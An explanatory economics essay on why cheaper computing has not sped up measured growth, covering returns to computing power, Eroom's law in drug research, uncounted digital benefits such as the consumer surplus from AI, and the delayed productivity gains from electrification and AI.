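The falling cost of a calculation is a poor guide to how much each calculation is worth. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares records of how much computing power engineers used in five fields with how well the resulting systems performed. In each field, performance improved by a roughly fixed amount every time computing power increased tenfold.

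| Field | Growth in computing power, per year | Gain from ten times as much computing | Variation in performance explained by computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 95% | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 51% | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 145% | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 70% | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

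The reason is clearest in chess. If players have ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height takes eight times as much computing.

The average error in American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, or about 1.5 percent a year, while computing power grew by about 50 percent a year. Weather forecasting therefore shows a gap much like the one between technology and income, but within a single activity, where no slow industry or neglected task explains it. If additional computing kept improving forecasts at the same rate, cutting the error by one more degree would take about a thousand times as much computing. This may still be worthwhile, since one estimate puts the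 value of weather forecasts to the American economy at $31.5 billion a year.

Whether gains look fixed depends partly on the scale, however. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with each 400 points multiplying a player's odds by ten, so the 242 points gained from tenfold computing multiply the odds by about four. Degrees of temperature don't measure economic value either, because a slightly more accurate forecast could decide whether a farmer saves a crop from frost.

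The figures probably also count some gains from better software as gains from computing power, because the two improved together. Thompson and his co-authors cite a calculation that a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer could have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in a match in 1997.

The evidence on protein folding and oil is more limited. About 200 papers on protein folding yielded usable computing-power figures for only five systems. The oil result comes from one company, BP, after Thompson and colleagues dropped three others for scarce or unreliable data. It also fits poorly with BP's history. It implies that extra computing added about 10 percentage points a year to BP's success rate while the exhaustion of easy sites subtracted 14. A net loss of four points a year could hardly have lasted for the two decades in question.

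Users often paid more in total even as computing became cheaper. The cost of the machines used for chess peaked when IBM was trying to beat Kasparov, and the cost of those used for Go peaked when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. If the price of computing stops falling, the cost of further progress in such fields will rise exponentially.

### Cheap sequencing and expensive drugs

The contrast between cheaper tools and costlier results is starker in biology. DNA sequencing has become far cheaper since 2001, and automated screening of compounds, X-ray crystallography and computational chemistry had already made many other steps of drug research faster or cheaper. Yet Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* shows that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved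 roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2010, falling about a hundredfold in total. Scannell and his co-authors named the trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards.

The number of approvals did not fall. It fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year until around 2010, while spending per drug kept rising.

Scannell blames much of this on past success. When a patent expires, generic copies often end up selling for around a tenth of the original price, and they work just as well. A new drug for the same disease has to be better than a cheap one that already works. Generics made up a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90 percent. Companies have therefore moved to diseases that defeated earlier researchers, such as advanced Alzheimer's, where they can find ideas easily and still struggle to turn them into useful drugs.

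In such diseases, researchers also lack good ways to predict what will work in people. They first test drugs on animals, on cells or in computer models, and Scannell argues that the accuracy of these tests matters more than their number. Suppose one candidate drug in 100 works. A good test passes 80 percent of the drugs that work and 5 percent of those that do not, so about one in seven of the drugs it passes will succeed in patients. A poor test passes 40 percent of the drugs that work and 20 percent of those that do not, so only about one in 50 will succeed. Screening ten times as many candidates with the poor test does not improve those odds, and it sends more failures into human trials, the expensive stage.

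Companies have little reason to develop better tests. They can patent a new molecule, but once a trial proves that a biological mechanism works, competitors can use that knowledge for free. The around 1,500 cancer drugs in human trials in 2018 had been chosen with laboratory models that, according to Scannell, almost everyone involved considered inadequate. Some of the most productive old methods are also no longer acceptable, since doctors in the 1950s and 1960s experimented on patients in ways that would now horrify people. Laermann-Nguyen and Backfisch (2021), in *Innovation crisis in the pharmaceutical industry?*, survey the wider literature and conclude that the causes are largely technological, with more projects failing and development taking longer.

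The decline stopped around 2010. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* counts 60 percent more drug approvals in 2010–2019 than in the previous decade, with a peak of 59 in 2018. R&D spending reached $83 billion in 2019, about ten times the annual level of the 1980s in real terms. Bloom and his co-authors, who adjust spending for graduate earnings, find that research productivity in drugs fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014.

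Cheap sequencing probably contributed to this recovery. Genetic tests help researchers identify which patients have a particular disease mechanism, and a disease caused by a single faulty gene is easier to reproduce in the laboratory. But many such diseases are rare, so the number of patients eligible for each new drug has fallen, and counting approvals therefore overstates the gain in health. Genetic methods have helped much less in building good laboratory models of common diseases, in which single genes matter less.

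### AI as a supply of researchers

If progress needs ever more researchers, AI might provide them. In a talk in May 2026, Jones described a scenario with billions of virtual research assistants, each running 100 times faster than a person. As a sign of AI's progress, he noted that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had done better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam.

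Suppose AI multiplies the economy's research effort tenfold overnight, and β is 2.6. Under the growth equation, TFP growth would jump from 1 to 10 percent a year, then fall back to 1 percent over about 35 years. By then, technology would be 2.4 times as productive as at the start. To keep growth at 10 percent, the supply of AI researchers would have to expand by 26 percent every year. The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown faster than that, so this may be possible if AI can do all the work of research. Feedback from faster growth to research would also help.

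If something other than a lack of ideas has been slowing growth, as Fort and her co-authors suggest, extra researchers will raise growth by less than the equation predicts. Their data end in 2021, too early to show the effect of current AI models.

Drug research shows where such limits might lie. Scannell expected AI to bring only modest gains in the near term. He drew on work published up to 2022, and AI has improved greatly since, but his main concern was that poor laboratory models produce unreliable data, and an AI system trained on those data will inherit their errors. AI researchers could help by designing better experiments and better disease models. They would still have to test their drugs in people, and faster thinking would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

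## The view that much of the gain is not counted

The explanations so far assume that income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year. Some economists and technologists think the true figure is higher. Statisticians estimate growth from what people spend, adjusted for price changes. They can therefore miss the gain from products that are new, free, or improved at no extra cost, and computing has produced many of each.

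Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that productivity was rising fast and that nobody had a good way to measure what Silicon Valley produced. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a critical essay from the American think tank FAI, quotes Kurzweil's 2024 book, which puts the missing output at several trillion dollars. As a student at MIT, Kurzweil used an IBM 7094 computer that the university had bought for about $3.1 million in 1963. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful, but adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, focuses on free services. People pay little or nothing for search engines, social media and most AI chatbots, so sales figures are a poor measure of what these services are worth to them.

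Uncounted gains can hide an acceleration in growth only if statisticians now miss more growth each year than they used to. Suppose measured growth is 2 percent a year, as it was before there were computers, and statisticians miss 1 percentage point. True growth is then 3 percent. If they missed just as much before computers, true growth was 3 percent then too.

### What the figures miss in a smartphone

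Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If Americans spend 5 percent more on phones and the index falls by 8 percent, the official figures show 14 percent more output. If the quality-adjusted price really fell by 20 percent, the correct figure is 31 percent.

Suppose a $700 phone with more storage and a better camera replaces a $600 model in the shops. Treating the two as the same product gives a price rise of 17 percent. To correct for quality, statisticians can use the hedonic method, which runs a regression on the prices and features of many phones to estimate how much buyers pay for each feature. If the extra storage is worth $60 and the better camera $90, the new phone would have cost $550 without them, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 8 percent. The method cannot value a feature that every phone on sale has. In 2016 the Bureau of Labor Statistics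 still made no explicit adjustment of this kind for mobile phones.

New products cause a different error, because a price index can track a product only after statisticians add it. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, note that mobile phones and video recorders entered the American consumer price index about a decade after they first appeared. By then their prices had fallen by around 80 percent, and the index missed the entire decline. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated that the late entry of mobile phones distorted the figures for telecommunications by about 2 percentage points a year for ten years. Telephones, telecommunications and internet access make up only 2.3 percent of consumer spending, so a similar error today would hide about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. Even if statisticians had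 added mobile phones immediately, the index would have left out what the first buyers gained from being able to own one.

Phones also replaced things that people used to buy. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to include, by one estimate that Nordhaus used, and took pictures as good as those from a $100 to $200 compact camera. When people stop buying compact cameras and film, recorded spending falls, even though, according to Varian, the world takes about 20 times as many photographs as before. By Nordhaus's crude estimate, the extra photographs were worth $25 billion a year in 2015, or 0.14 percent of American GDP. Maps and search engines on the phone are free because advertisers pay for them. GDP treats advertising as a cost of selling other products, so it leaves out most of what users get from these services.

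### Two centuries of artificial light

In the 1990s, Nordhaus gave the classic demonstration of how much a price index can miss by reconstructing the historical price of lighting. Ordinary indexes followed the prices of candles, lamp oil, gas and electricity, but Nordhaus priced the light itself, in lumen-hours. He tested some of the older devices, including a Roman oil lamp, with a light meter. A 100-watt incandescent bulb gives off 1,000 lumen-hours in about 40 minutes. To buy that much light, an average worker had to work more than five hours in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992.

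When households switched from candles to gas and later to electricity, the makers of ordinary indexes joined one price series to the next without comparing how much light each source gave. Nordhaus calculated that such indexes understate the growth in lighting since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600, an error of more than 3.5 percent a year for nearly two centuries.

Lighting shows that official figures can miss enormous gains, but it is weak evidence that computers have sped up growth in a way the figures fail to capture. Much of the uncounted gain from lighting came before the first electronic computer, so growth in the age of the light bulb was also faster than the official figures show.

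### Paying people to give up AI

If a person would pay up to $30 for something that costs $10, GDP records only the $10. Economists call the other $20 consumer surplus. Brynjolfsson and several co-authors have proposed a measure called GDP-B, with B for benefits, that accounts for changes in this surplus. They estimate it with choice experiments, in which they offer people money to give up a product for a while. In their Facebook experiments, some participants received the money only if they stopped using it. The results implied that including Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth.

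In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI. They surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, with samples that matched the adult population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person answered one question about whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month in exchange for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve up to $500 is the average value of a month's access. Multiplying that by the number of users and by 12 gives the total value for a year.

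| | Average value per user, per month | Median value | Users | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | – | 82.3 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | slightly lower | – | more than in March | $183 billion |

The July 2026 total comes from Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that updates the estimates. Collis gives the calculation for 2024. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson compare the $97 billion for 2024 with the main AI companies' American revenue of only about $7 billion.

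The totals depend heavily on a minority of users. In March 2026, about 12 percent refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The total could also be too low, because some of those who refused $500 might have refused $1,000.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer a hypothetical question differently from a real offer. Another problem is that nearly half the users in the March survey used AI for work. If it helps them produce more for their employers, that part of its value may already be in GDP.

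The estimated total rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, or about 0.2 percent of American GDP. If the estimates are right, including AI would have added about 0.2 percentage points to growth that year. A free service adds to growth only while its value is rising, so one worth a constant $1 trillion a year would add nothing.

Kurzweil uses a simpler method, valuing the time people spend online at the minimum wage. With 72 percent of 258 million American adults on social media, and an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook, he estimates the value of Facebook use at $287 billion in 2020. His estimate for all social media is more than $1 trillion a year. This method counts the time users give up as a benefit to them. If Facebook became so slow that everything took twice as long, its estimated value would double. Someone who gives up an hour of television for an hour of Facebook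 gains only the difference in value between the two. Kurzweil's comparison with the IBM 7094 also exaggerates the gain, as valuing today's genomes at 2001 prices would.

### Value to users and economic output

Byrne and colleagues argue that the benefits of Facebook and Google mostly lie outside the market economy. Consumers mainly spend time on these services rather than money, as they do when they watch television or play football with their children. GDP has never included the enjoyment people get from such activities. They think GDP could at most add the value of the online advertising that pays for the services, which is too small to affect growth much.

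Comparing growth before and after the internet requires the same measure for both periods. Adding the surplus from search engines to today's GDP, without adding the surplus from radio, television and antibiotics to earlier GDP, would make growth appear to accelerate only because the measure had changed. Large uncounted benefits are also normal for inventions. In a 2004 paper that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 3 percent of the total gains from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

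Value to users can rise even while measured productivity falls. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* gives the example of Amazon, which needs a website, warehouses and trucks to sell a product. To sell the same product with AI, it will also need a language model, data centres and people to run them. Customers may find it much easier to shop, but productivity falls in the official figures because each sale uses more resources.

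FAI points out that governments can tax sales and wages but not the enjoyment of a free service, so uncounted benefits will not help to pay for health care or pensions. These benefits may make people better off than their incomes suggest, but they do not explain why cheap computing has not led workers to produce far more of the things that GDP does count.

### Whether the error has grown

Smartphones and social media spread quickly after 2004, yet growth in American labour productivity fell from 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 percent in 2005–15. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, estimates that GDP in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person, if the old pace had continued. If undercounting explains the whole slowdown, the average American in 2015 must have received $8,400 of uncounted benefits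 that did not exist in 2004.

Syverson found several reasons to doubt this view. Productivity slowed in dozens of countries at about the same time. If the growth was missed because digital products are poorly measured, the slowdown should look worst in the countries that produce or use the most of them, but Syverson found no sign of this in the 30 or so countries with enough data. Most published estimates of the internet's value to consumers were less than a tenth of the missing $2.7 trillion. Even the largest, which put a generous price on the time people spend online, was only about a third of it.

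If the missing output were real, true labour productivity in the industries that make and service digital technology would also have had to rise by an implausible 363 percent in 11 years, or 15 percent a year.

Another version of the argument is that companies pay workers to make products and then give the products away. Total income would then exceed recorded output, because the wages are recorded as income but the free products are not recorded as output. Income did exceed output after 2004, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP. But the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and it came from unusually high profits, while labour income fell. Syverson treats none of these tests as decisive on its own, but together they make it hard to attribute much of the slowdown to undercounting.

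Byrne and colleagues corrected the official figures, in which the price of information technology bought as investment fell by 6 percent a year during the boom but by only 1 percent a year after 2004. They concluded that the official index understated the fall in computer and communication equipment prices in both periods, and by somewhat more after 2004.

But by then the United States was making much less of this equipment. GDP covers only domestic production. An imported computer adds to investment, but statisticians then subtract the same amount as an import, so an error in its price largely cancels out. Suppose an industry makes up 2 percent of output and the figures understate its growth by 10 percentage points a year. Measured growth for the whole economy is then 0.2 points too low. If the error rises to 15 points but the industry shrinks to 1 percent of output, measured growth is only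 0.15 points too low.

Byrne and his co-authors also adjusted for software, online shopping, faster internet access, globalisation, fracking, and spending on intangible assets such as new business methods. Together, the corrections raised productivity growth after 2004 but raised it more in 1995–2004, which made the slowdown in labour productivity slightly larger. The slowdown in TFP became slightly smaller. Productivity growth also slowed in wholesaling, retailing, most of manufacturing and the utilities, where output is relatively easy to measure.

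Some older errors have probably become smaller. In the 1990s the Boskin Commission, a group of economists advising Congress, estimated that missed quality improvements and new goods were worth at least 0.5 percent a year. The statistical agencies adopted many of its recommendations before 2004.

### Technology that businesses buy

Nordhaus sets a limit on the error by looking at who buys information technology. In 2002, Americans spent $1,217 billion on it, about 11 percent of GDP, and businesses bought 77 percent of the total. Suppose an airline buys software that helps it use its planes more efficiently, and statisticians underestimate the software's quality. The airline still carries more passengers with the same recorded inputs, so the gain appears as higher productivity in air travel. On this argument, gains can go uncounted only in what consumers buy, about 2.5 percent of GDP.

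Nordhaus then supposed that the figures understate productivity growth in these consumer products by 10 percentage points a year, which he considered an upper limit. The working paper puts the effect on total growth at 0.025 percentage points a year, but this is a decimal error, since a 10-point understatement in 2.5 percent of the economy comes to 0.25 points. That is about a sixth of the slowdown Syverson examined, so it is not negligible. But it would explain that much of the slowdown only if there had been no such understatement before 2005.

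The argument about business purchases does not always hold. Computers that firms buy as equipment count as investment, which is part of GDP, so errors in their prices affect measured GDP. Gains can also go uncounted if the buyer's output is hard to measure. If a hospital uses better software to make more accurate diagnoses, the figures may not show an improvement in either the software or the diagnoses.

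Nordhaus therefore looked for hidden gains in other industries, especially those whose output is easier to measure. If businesses were getting far more computing than the figures show, TFP should have grown faster in these industries. Nordhaus found no general acceleration. Between 1987–2000 and 2000–2014, annual TFP growth rose from 2.1 to 3.2 percent in air transport, but it fell from 2.1 to 0.6 percent in rail transport and from 1.1 to −0.2 percent in trucking.

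### The case for a growing error

Nakamura (2020) makes the main argument for this view in *Evidence of Accelerating Mismeasurement of Growth and Inflation in the U.S.* He suggests that official figures may understate growth by 2 percentage points a year or more, and that the error has grown by nearly 1 point this century.

One of his examples is Amazon, which often charges less than ordinary shops. Statisticians treat the lower price as a sign of worse service, although many customers prefer home delivery. They also drive to the shops less, which reduces their recorded spending on petrol. Apple designs the iPhone in California but has it assembled abroad, so the phone enters the American figures as an import, and GDP leaves out the export of Apple's designs and software to the factories. Health care and education may matter more, because they are large and growing sectors and the official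 figures do not adjust for advances in medical knowledge or teaching.

Nakamura also compares recent growth with the years before 1995, whereas Syverson and Byrne and colleagues both compare it with the boom of 1995–2004. Labour productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year in 1974–94, only 0.2 points faster than in 2005–15. If the error has grown by a point since then, true productivity growth has risen, not fallen. Nakamura calls the evidence for this very incomplete, and he mainly concludes that economic measurement has become more uncertain.

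There is no regular data series on uncounted gains that could show whether they are large. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which follows signs of a sharp acceleration in growth, leaves them out for this reason. The lab plans to use GDP-B to fill the gap.

Even Nakamura's estimate would imply only a modest acceleration. If official income per person grows by 2 percent a year and the error has risen from 1 percentage point to 2, true growth has risen from 3 to 4 percent. For true growth to have doubled, the error would have had to increase much more. If the old error was 0.5 points, true growth would have had to rise from 2.5 to 5 percent, and statisticians would now be missing new benefits worth 3 percent of GDP every year. That is more than $900 billion, or about 14 times the rise in the estimated value of AI services in the year to July 2026.

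## The view that the gains arrive late

Gains may also be missing from the figures because they have not happened yet. On this view, a new technology raises productivity only after firms have reorganised their work around it, which can take decades, and Solow looked for the gains before firms had done so.

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made this case in 1990 by comparing computers with electric power. He noted that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos (machines that generate electricity) everywhere but in the productivity statistics. The light bulb and the first central power stations were then about 20 years old, as the memory chip and the microprocessor were in 1990. In 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery.

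### How factories adopted the electric motor

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories moved from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, even if that meant moving materials back and forth across the building. A broken shaft could stop a whole room.

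Factories began using electric motors around 1883, at first only to replace the steam engine. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. A few put a motor on every machine, which let them remove the shafts altogether.

Manufacturers gained more from rearranging their factories than from cheaper power. Fuel usually made up no more than 3 percent of a product's cost, and dividing machines into groups typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, or less than 1 percent of total cost. With the shafts gone, a firm could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports of producing 20 or 30 percent more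 with the same floor space, machines and workers. These were enthusiasts' own estimates, but even a fraction of such a gain would have been worth more than the saving on coal.

Most firms took this step slowly because their steam-powered plants still worked and the best layouts required a new building. Architects and electrical engineers had to learn the new designs one site at a time, as David pointed out in 1990. Individual motors also needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared one, because each had to handle its own machine's peak load. One Maine shoe factory was still turning its old shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

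The gains appeared in the 1920s. Between 1919 and 1929, according to the figures Devine uses, American manufacturers raised their output by 64 percent with 5 percent fewer hours of labour and only 8 percent more capital. David and Wright (1999), in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, report that TFP in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year in this decade, up from less than 1 percent a year in the three decades before. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. In David's 1990 analysis, the spread of motors on the factory floor accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration.

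Electrification had a much smaller long-run effect on the whole economy. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that American TFP growth stayed close to 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966 and was only slightly higher after 1929 than before. Electrification may have helped sustain that rate, but it did not raise it much.

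### The comparison with computers

In the same essay, David compared the spread of computers with that of motors. He measured the spread of computers by their share of the services of all business equipment, meaning the quality-adjusted work the equipment does in a year.

| Electric motors' share of factory power | Computers' share of equipment services |
|---|---|
| 1889: under 0.5% | 1979: 0.6% |
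| 1899: about 5% | 1985: 4.9% |
| 1904: 11% | 1990: 13.8% |
| 1909: 25% | 1992: 18.4% |
| about 1914: 38% | 1997: just under 38% (extrapolated) |
| 1920s: more than 50% | |
| 1929: 78% | |

The motors that mattered most for productivity were those that drove tools on the factory floor. Their capacity grew by 26.2 percent a year relative to total factory power between 1899 and 1914, almost exactly the rate at which computers' share grew between 1979 and 1997. Motors as a whole seem to have spread more slowly, taking 25 years to spread as far as computers did in 18.

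David expected the largest gains to come after half of factories had switched. Each factory that switches lowers average costs once, so costs fall fastest when the most factories are switching. A rise in adoption from 5 to 10 percent doubles the number of users but adds only five factories in every 100, while a rise from 45 to 60 percent adds 15.

The economist Jack Triplett objected that computers were getting cheaper far faster than electricity had, so the timing of electricity's gains was a poor guide to the timing of those from computers. David replied with an estimate that the real price of computer services, including software, fell by only 7.9 percent a year in 1987–93, compared with 7.0 percent a year for the price of electricity between 1899 and 1948. He argued that the figure for computers was modest partly because new software used up much of the hardware's extra speed. His better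 reply was that factories had changed slowly because buildings, skills and working methods changed slowly, not because of the price of power.

David also warned against using the comparison as a forecast. Although it showed in 1990 that disappointment was premature, it did not prove that a surge was inevitable.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) describe the delay more precisely in *The Productivity J-Curve*. They study general purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries adapt to their own needs. To benefit from one, a firm has to redesign its processes, train its staff and often change its products. This work is an investment, because it costs money now and pays off for years, but statisticians mostly treat it as a running cost.

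Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. Ten of them spend two years working out how to use a new computer system instead of making goods. The new methods they develop are worth $1 million a year, as much as the goods they would have made. In the third year they return to production, and the firm's output is 10 percent higher than at the start.

| | Recorded output | Output including new methods | Recorded output per worker |
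|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Years 1 and 2 | $9 million | $10 million | $90,000 |
| Year 3 onwards | $11 million | $11 million | $110,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10 percent, although everyone is as busy as before and making something valuable. It then rises by 22 percent, to above where it started. On a chart, this looks roughly like a letter J.

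The later figures for TFP growth are too high. The new methods cost the firm $2 million in lost output. If this investment must earn 25 percent a year to cover interest and obsolescence, $0.5 million of the extra $1 million a year is a return on it. TFP has risen by about 5 percent, but statisticians who leave the methods out of the firm's capital will record 10 percent.

Unrecorded investment distorts the measured growth of a whole economy only when that investment rises or falls relative to output. If a tenth of all workers are always reorganising something, recorded output is too low every year, but its growth rate is about right.

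Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much investment of this kind accompanied computer hardware and software. When they included it, American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. If that difference built up evenly over 40 years, TFP grew a little under 0.4 percentage points a year faster than recorded. This is a large correction to TFP growth of around 1 percent a year, but it only slightly narrows the gap between computing growth and income growth.

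### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that AI had reached the rising part of the curve. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his calculation that American productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. Brynjolfsson wrote that the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". He relied on revised figures showing that the economy added 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from an earlier estimate of 584,000, while still growing at a healthy pace. He cautioned that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm the trend.

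Later figures were weaker. Early estimates suggested that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter, but the first official figure was 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated productivity growth for 2025 at about 1.9 percent. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports the official figures, which were 2.1 percent for the year and 2.5 percent from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025.

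Quarterly figures are especially unreliable. Statisticians annualise them, reporting how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. A figure of 4.9 percent therefore represents a rise of only 1.2 percent in three months, and a small revision to output changes the annualised rate a lot. The March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave a rate for the fourth quarter of 2025 that was one percentage point higher than the later estimate. The Bureau's first estimate for the year to the third quarter of 2026, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was too low.

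| Period | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025, annualised | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualised | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.4% |

In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics had also reported 4.9 percent for the third quarter of 2025. It has evidently lowered that figure since, because in December 2026 it described the 4.9 percent for the third quarter of 2026 as the highest since 2020.

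The newest figure is still strong. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, links the December revision to an increase in estimated GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. Employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the quarter, and total hours did not change. But productivity grew at a rate of only 2.1 percent in the second quarter, and the third quarter accounted for about half of the year's rise.

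The longer comparison in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' December release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), is more informative. Labour productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but almost the same as the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. So far, productivity growth has returned to about its long-run average after a weak decade.

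The timing also makes it hard to credit AI with starting the recovery. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and puts productivity growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7 percent a year. ChatGPT was only about a month old at the start of that period. The J-curve also predicts weak measured growth while firms are investing and learning, which they should have been doing in these years.

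Firms were also still using AI for only a small part of their work. According to a survey cited by The Economist, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but it was involved in only 5.7 percent of working hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. Studies in real workplaces find average productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent on the tasks where people use it. Applied to the 1.6-point rise in the share of working hours, those gains would add about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth.

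The Economist considers this too generous, because people may waste the time they save or spend it correcting poor AI output. Another survey found that nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. The calculation is a weaker guide to late 2026, because the data on hours are from mid-2025 and some of the trials used AI models from 2023. At a gain of 25 percent per task, AI would add one percentage point a year to productivity growth if its share of working hours rose by four percentage points every year.

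Other causes could explain much of the rest. When demand picks up, firms often get more out of their existing staff before they hire, which raises output per hour for a while. This resembles Tedeschi's explanation that firms are making better use of existing capital. Tighter immigration policy also removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. If 1 percent of workers leave and each produced half the average, output per worker rises by 0.5 percent even though nobody has become more productive.

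The December release gives mixed evidence. Productivity in nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0 percent over the year, which looks like the harvest that Brynjolfsson described. But these companies produce more than half of all business output, so productivity in the rest of business would have had to fall for overall business productivity to rise by only 2.4 percent. More likely, the two measures are inconsistent, and the corporate figure is still preliminary. In manufacturing, which led the surge of the 1920s, productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the year and has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019.

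### Data centres and GDP growth

Investment in AI has also raised GDP, and this effect depends little on how well anyone uses the technology. GDP includes the value of a new data centre as soon as it is built, even if it later stands idle. The Economist reports an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard University that investment in data centres and similar projects accounted for about nine-tenths of America's growth in the first half of 2025. If the estimate counts all such spending, it overstates the effect on American production, because firms import much of the equipment.

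A building boom can raise GDP without raising output per hour. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 with ten hours of work, or $100 an hour, and the next year people work an extra 0.3 hours to build a $30 data centre. GDP rises by 3 percent, but output per hour is still $100. If the project takes only 0.2 hours, because the industries involved have unusually high output per worker, output per hour rises by 1 percent. That gain comes from a shift of work towards those industries and would disappear if the building stopped. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, cited by The Economist, found underlying productivity gains close to zero after excluding the effect of such investment.

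The boom also does not match the first phase of the J-curve. Statisticians record data centres as investment, so building them raises measured output from the start. The dip in that phase comes from retraining and reorganisation, which statisticians do not record as investment.

Once a data centre is running, it adds to the capital that people work with and can raise output per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves out the contribution of recorded capital, so it is a better sign of whether the delayed gains have begun to arrive. In 2025, TFP grew at about its average pace for 2017–24.

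### What would count against the view

The claim that the gains arrive late can be tested only if it includes a time limit. Electricity suggests one possible limit, since the surge in manufacturing began 38 years after the first central power stations and lasted about ten years. The microprocessor appeared around 1971, so the same timing would put its surge between 2009 and 2019. American productivity growth in those years was well below its long-run average.

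Computers and electricity match better when compared by adoption instead of years. On David's measure, computers had nearly reached 38 percent in 1997 and probably passed 50 percent within a few years, around the time of the productivity boom of 1995–2004. The gains did arrive late, but growth fell back after about a decade, much as it did in the electrified factories of the 1920s. The microprocessor is now more than half a century old, so delay is no longer a convincing reason why computers have not raised the long-run growth rate.

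The argument is stronger for AI, which is at a much earlier stage of adoption. AI was used in 5.7 percent of working hours in mid-2025, which is close to electric motors' share of factory power in 1899, although the two measures are not equivalent. Small effects so far are consistent with the view, but they are equally consistent with AI never having large ones. A fairer test will be possible when AI is used in more than half of working hours. If TFP growth is still below 1 percent a year several years after that, the view will have proved wrong for AI.

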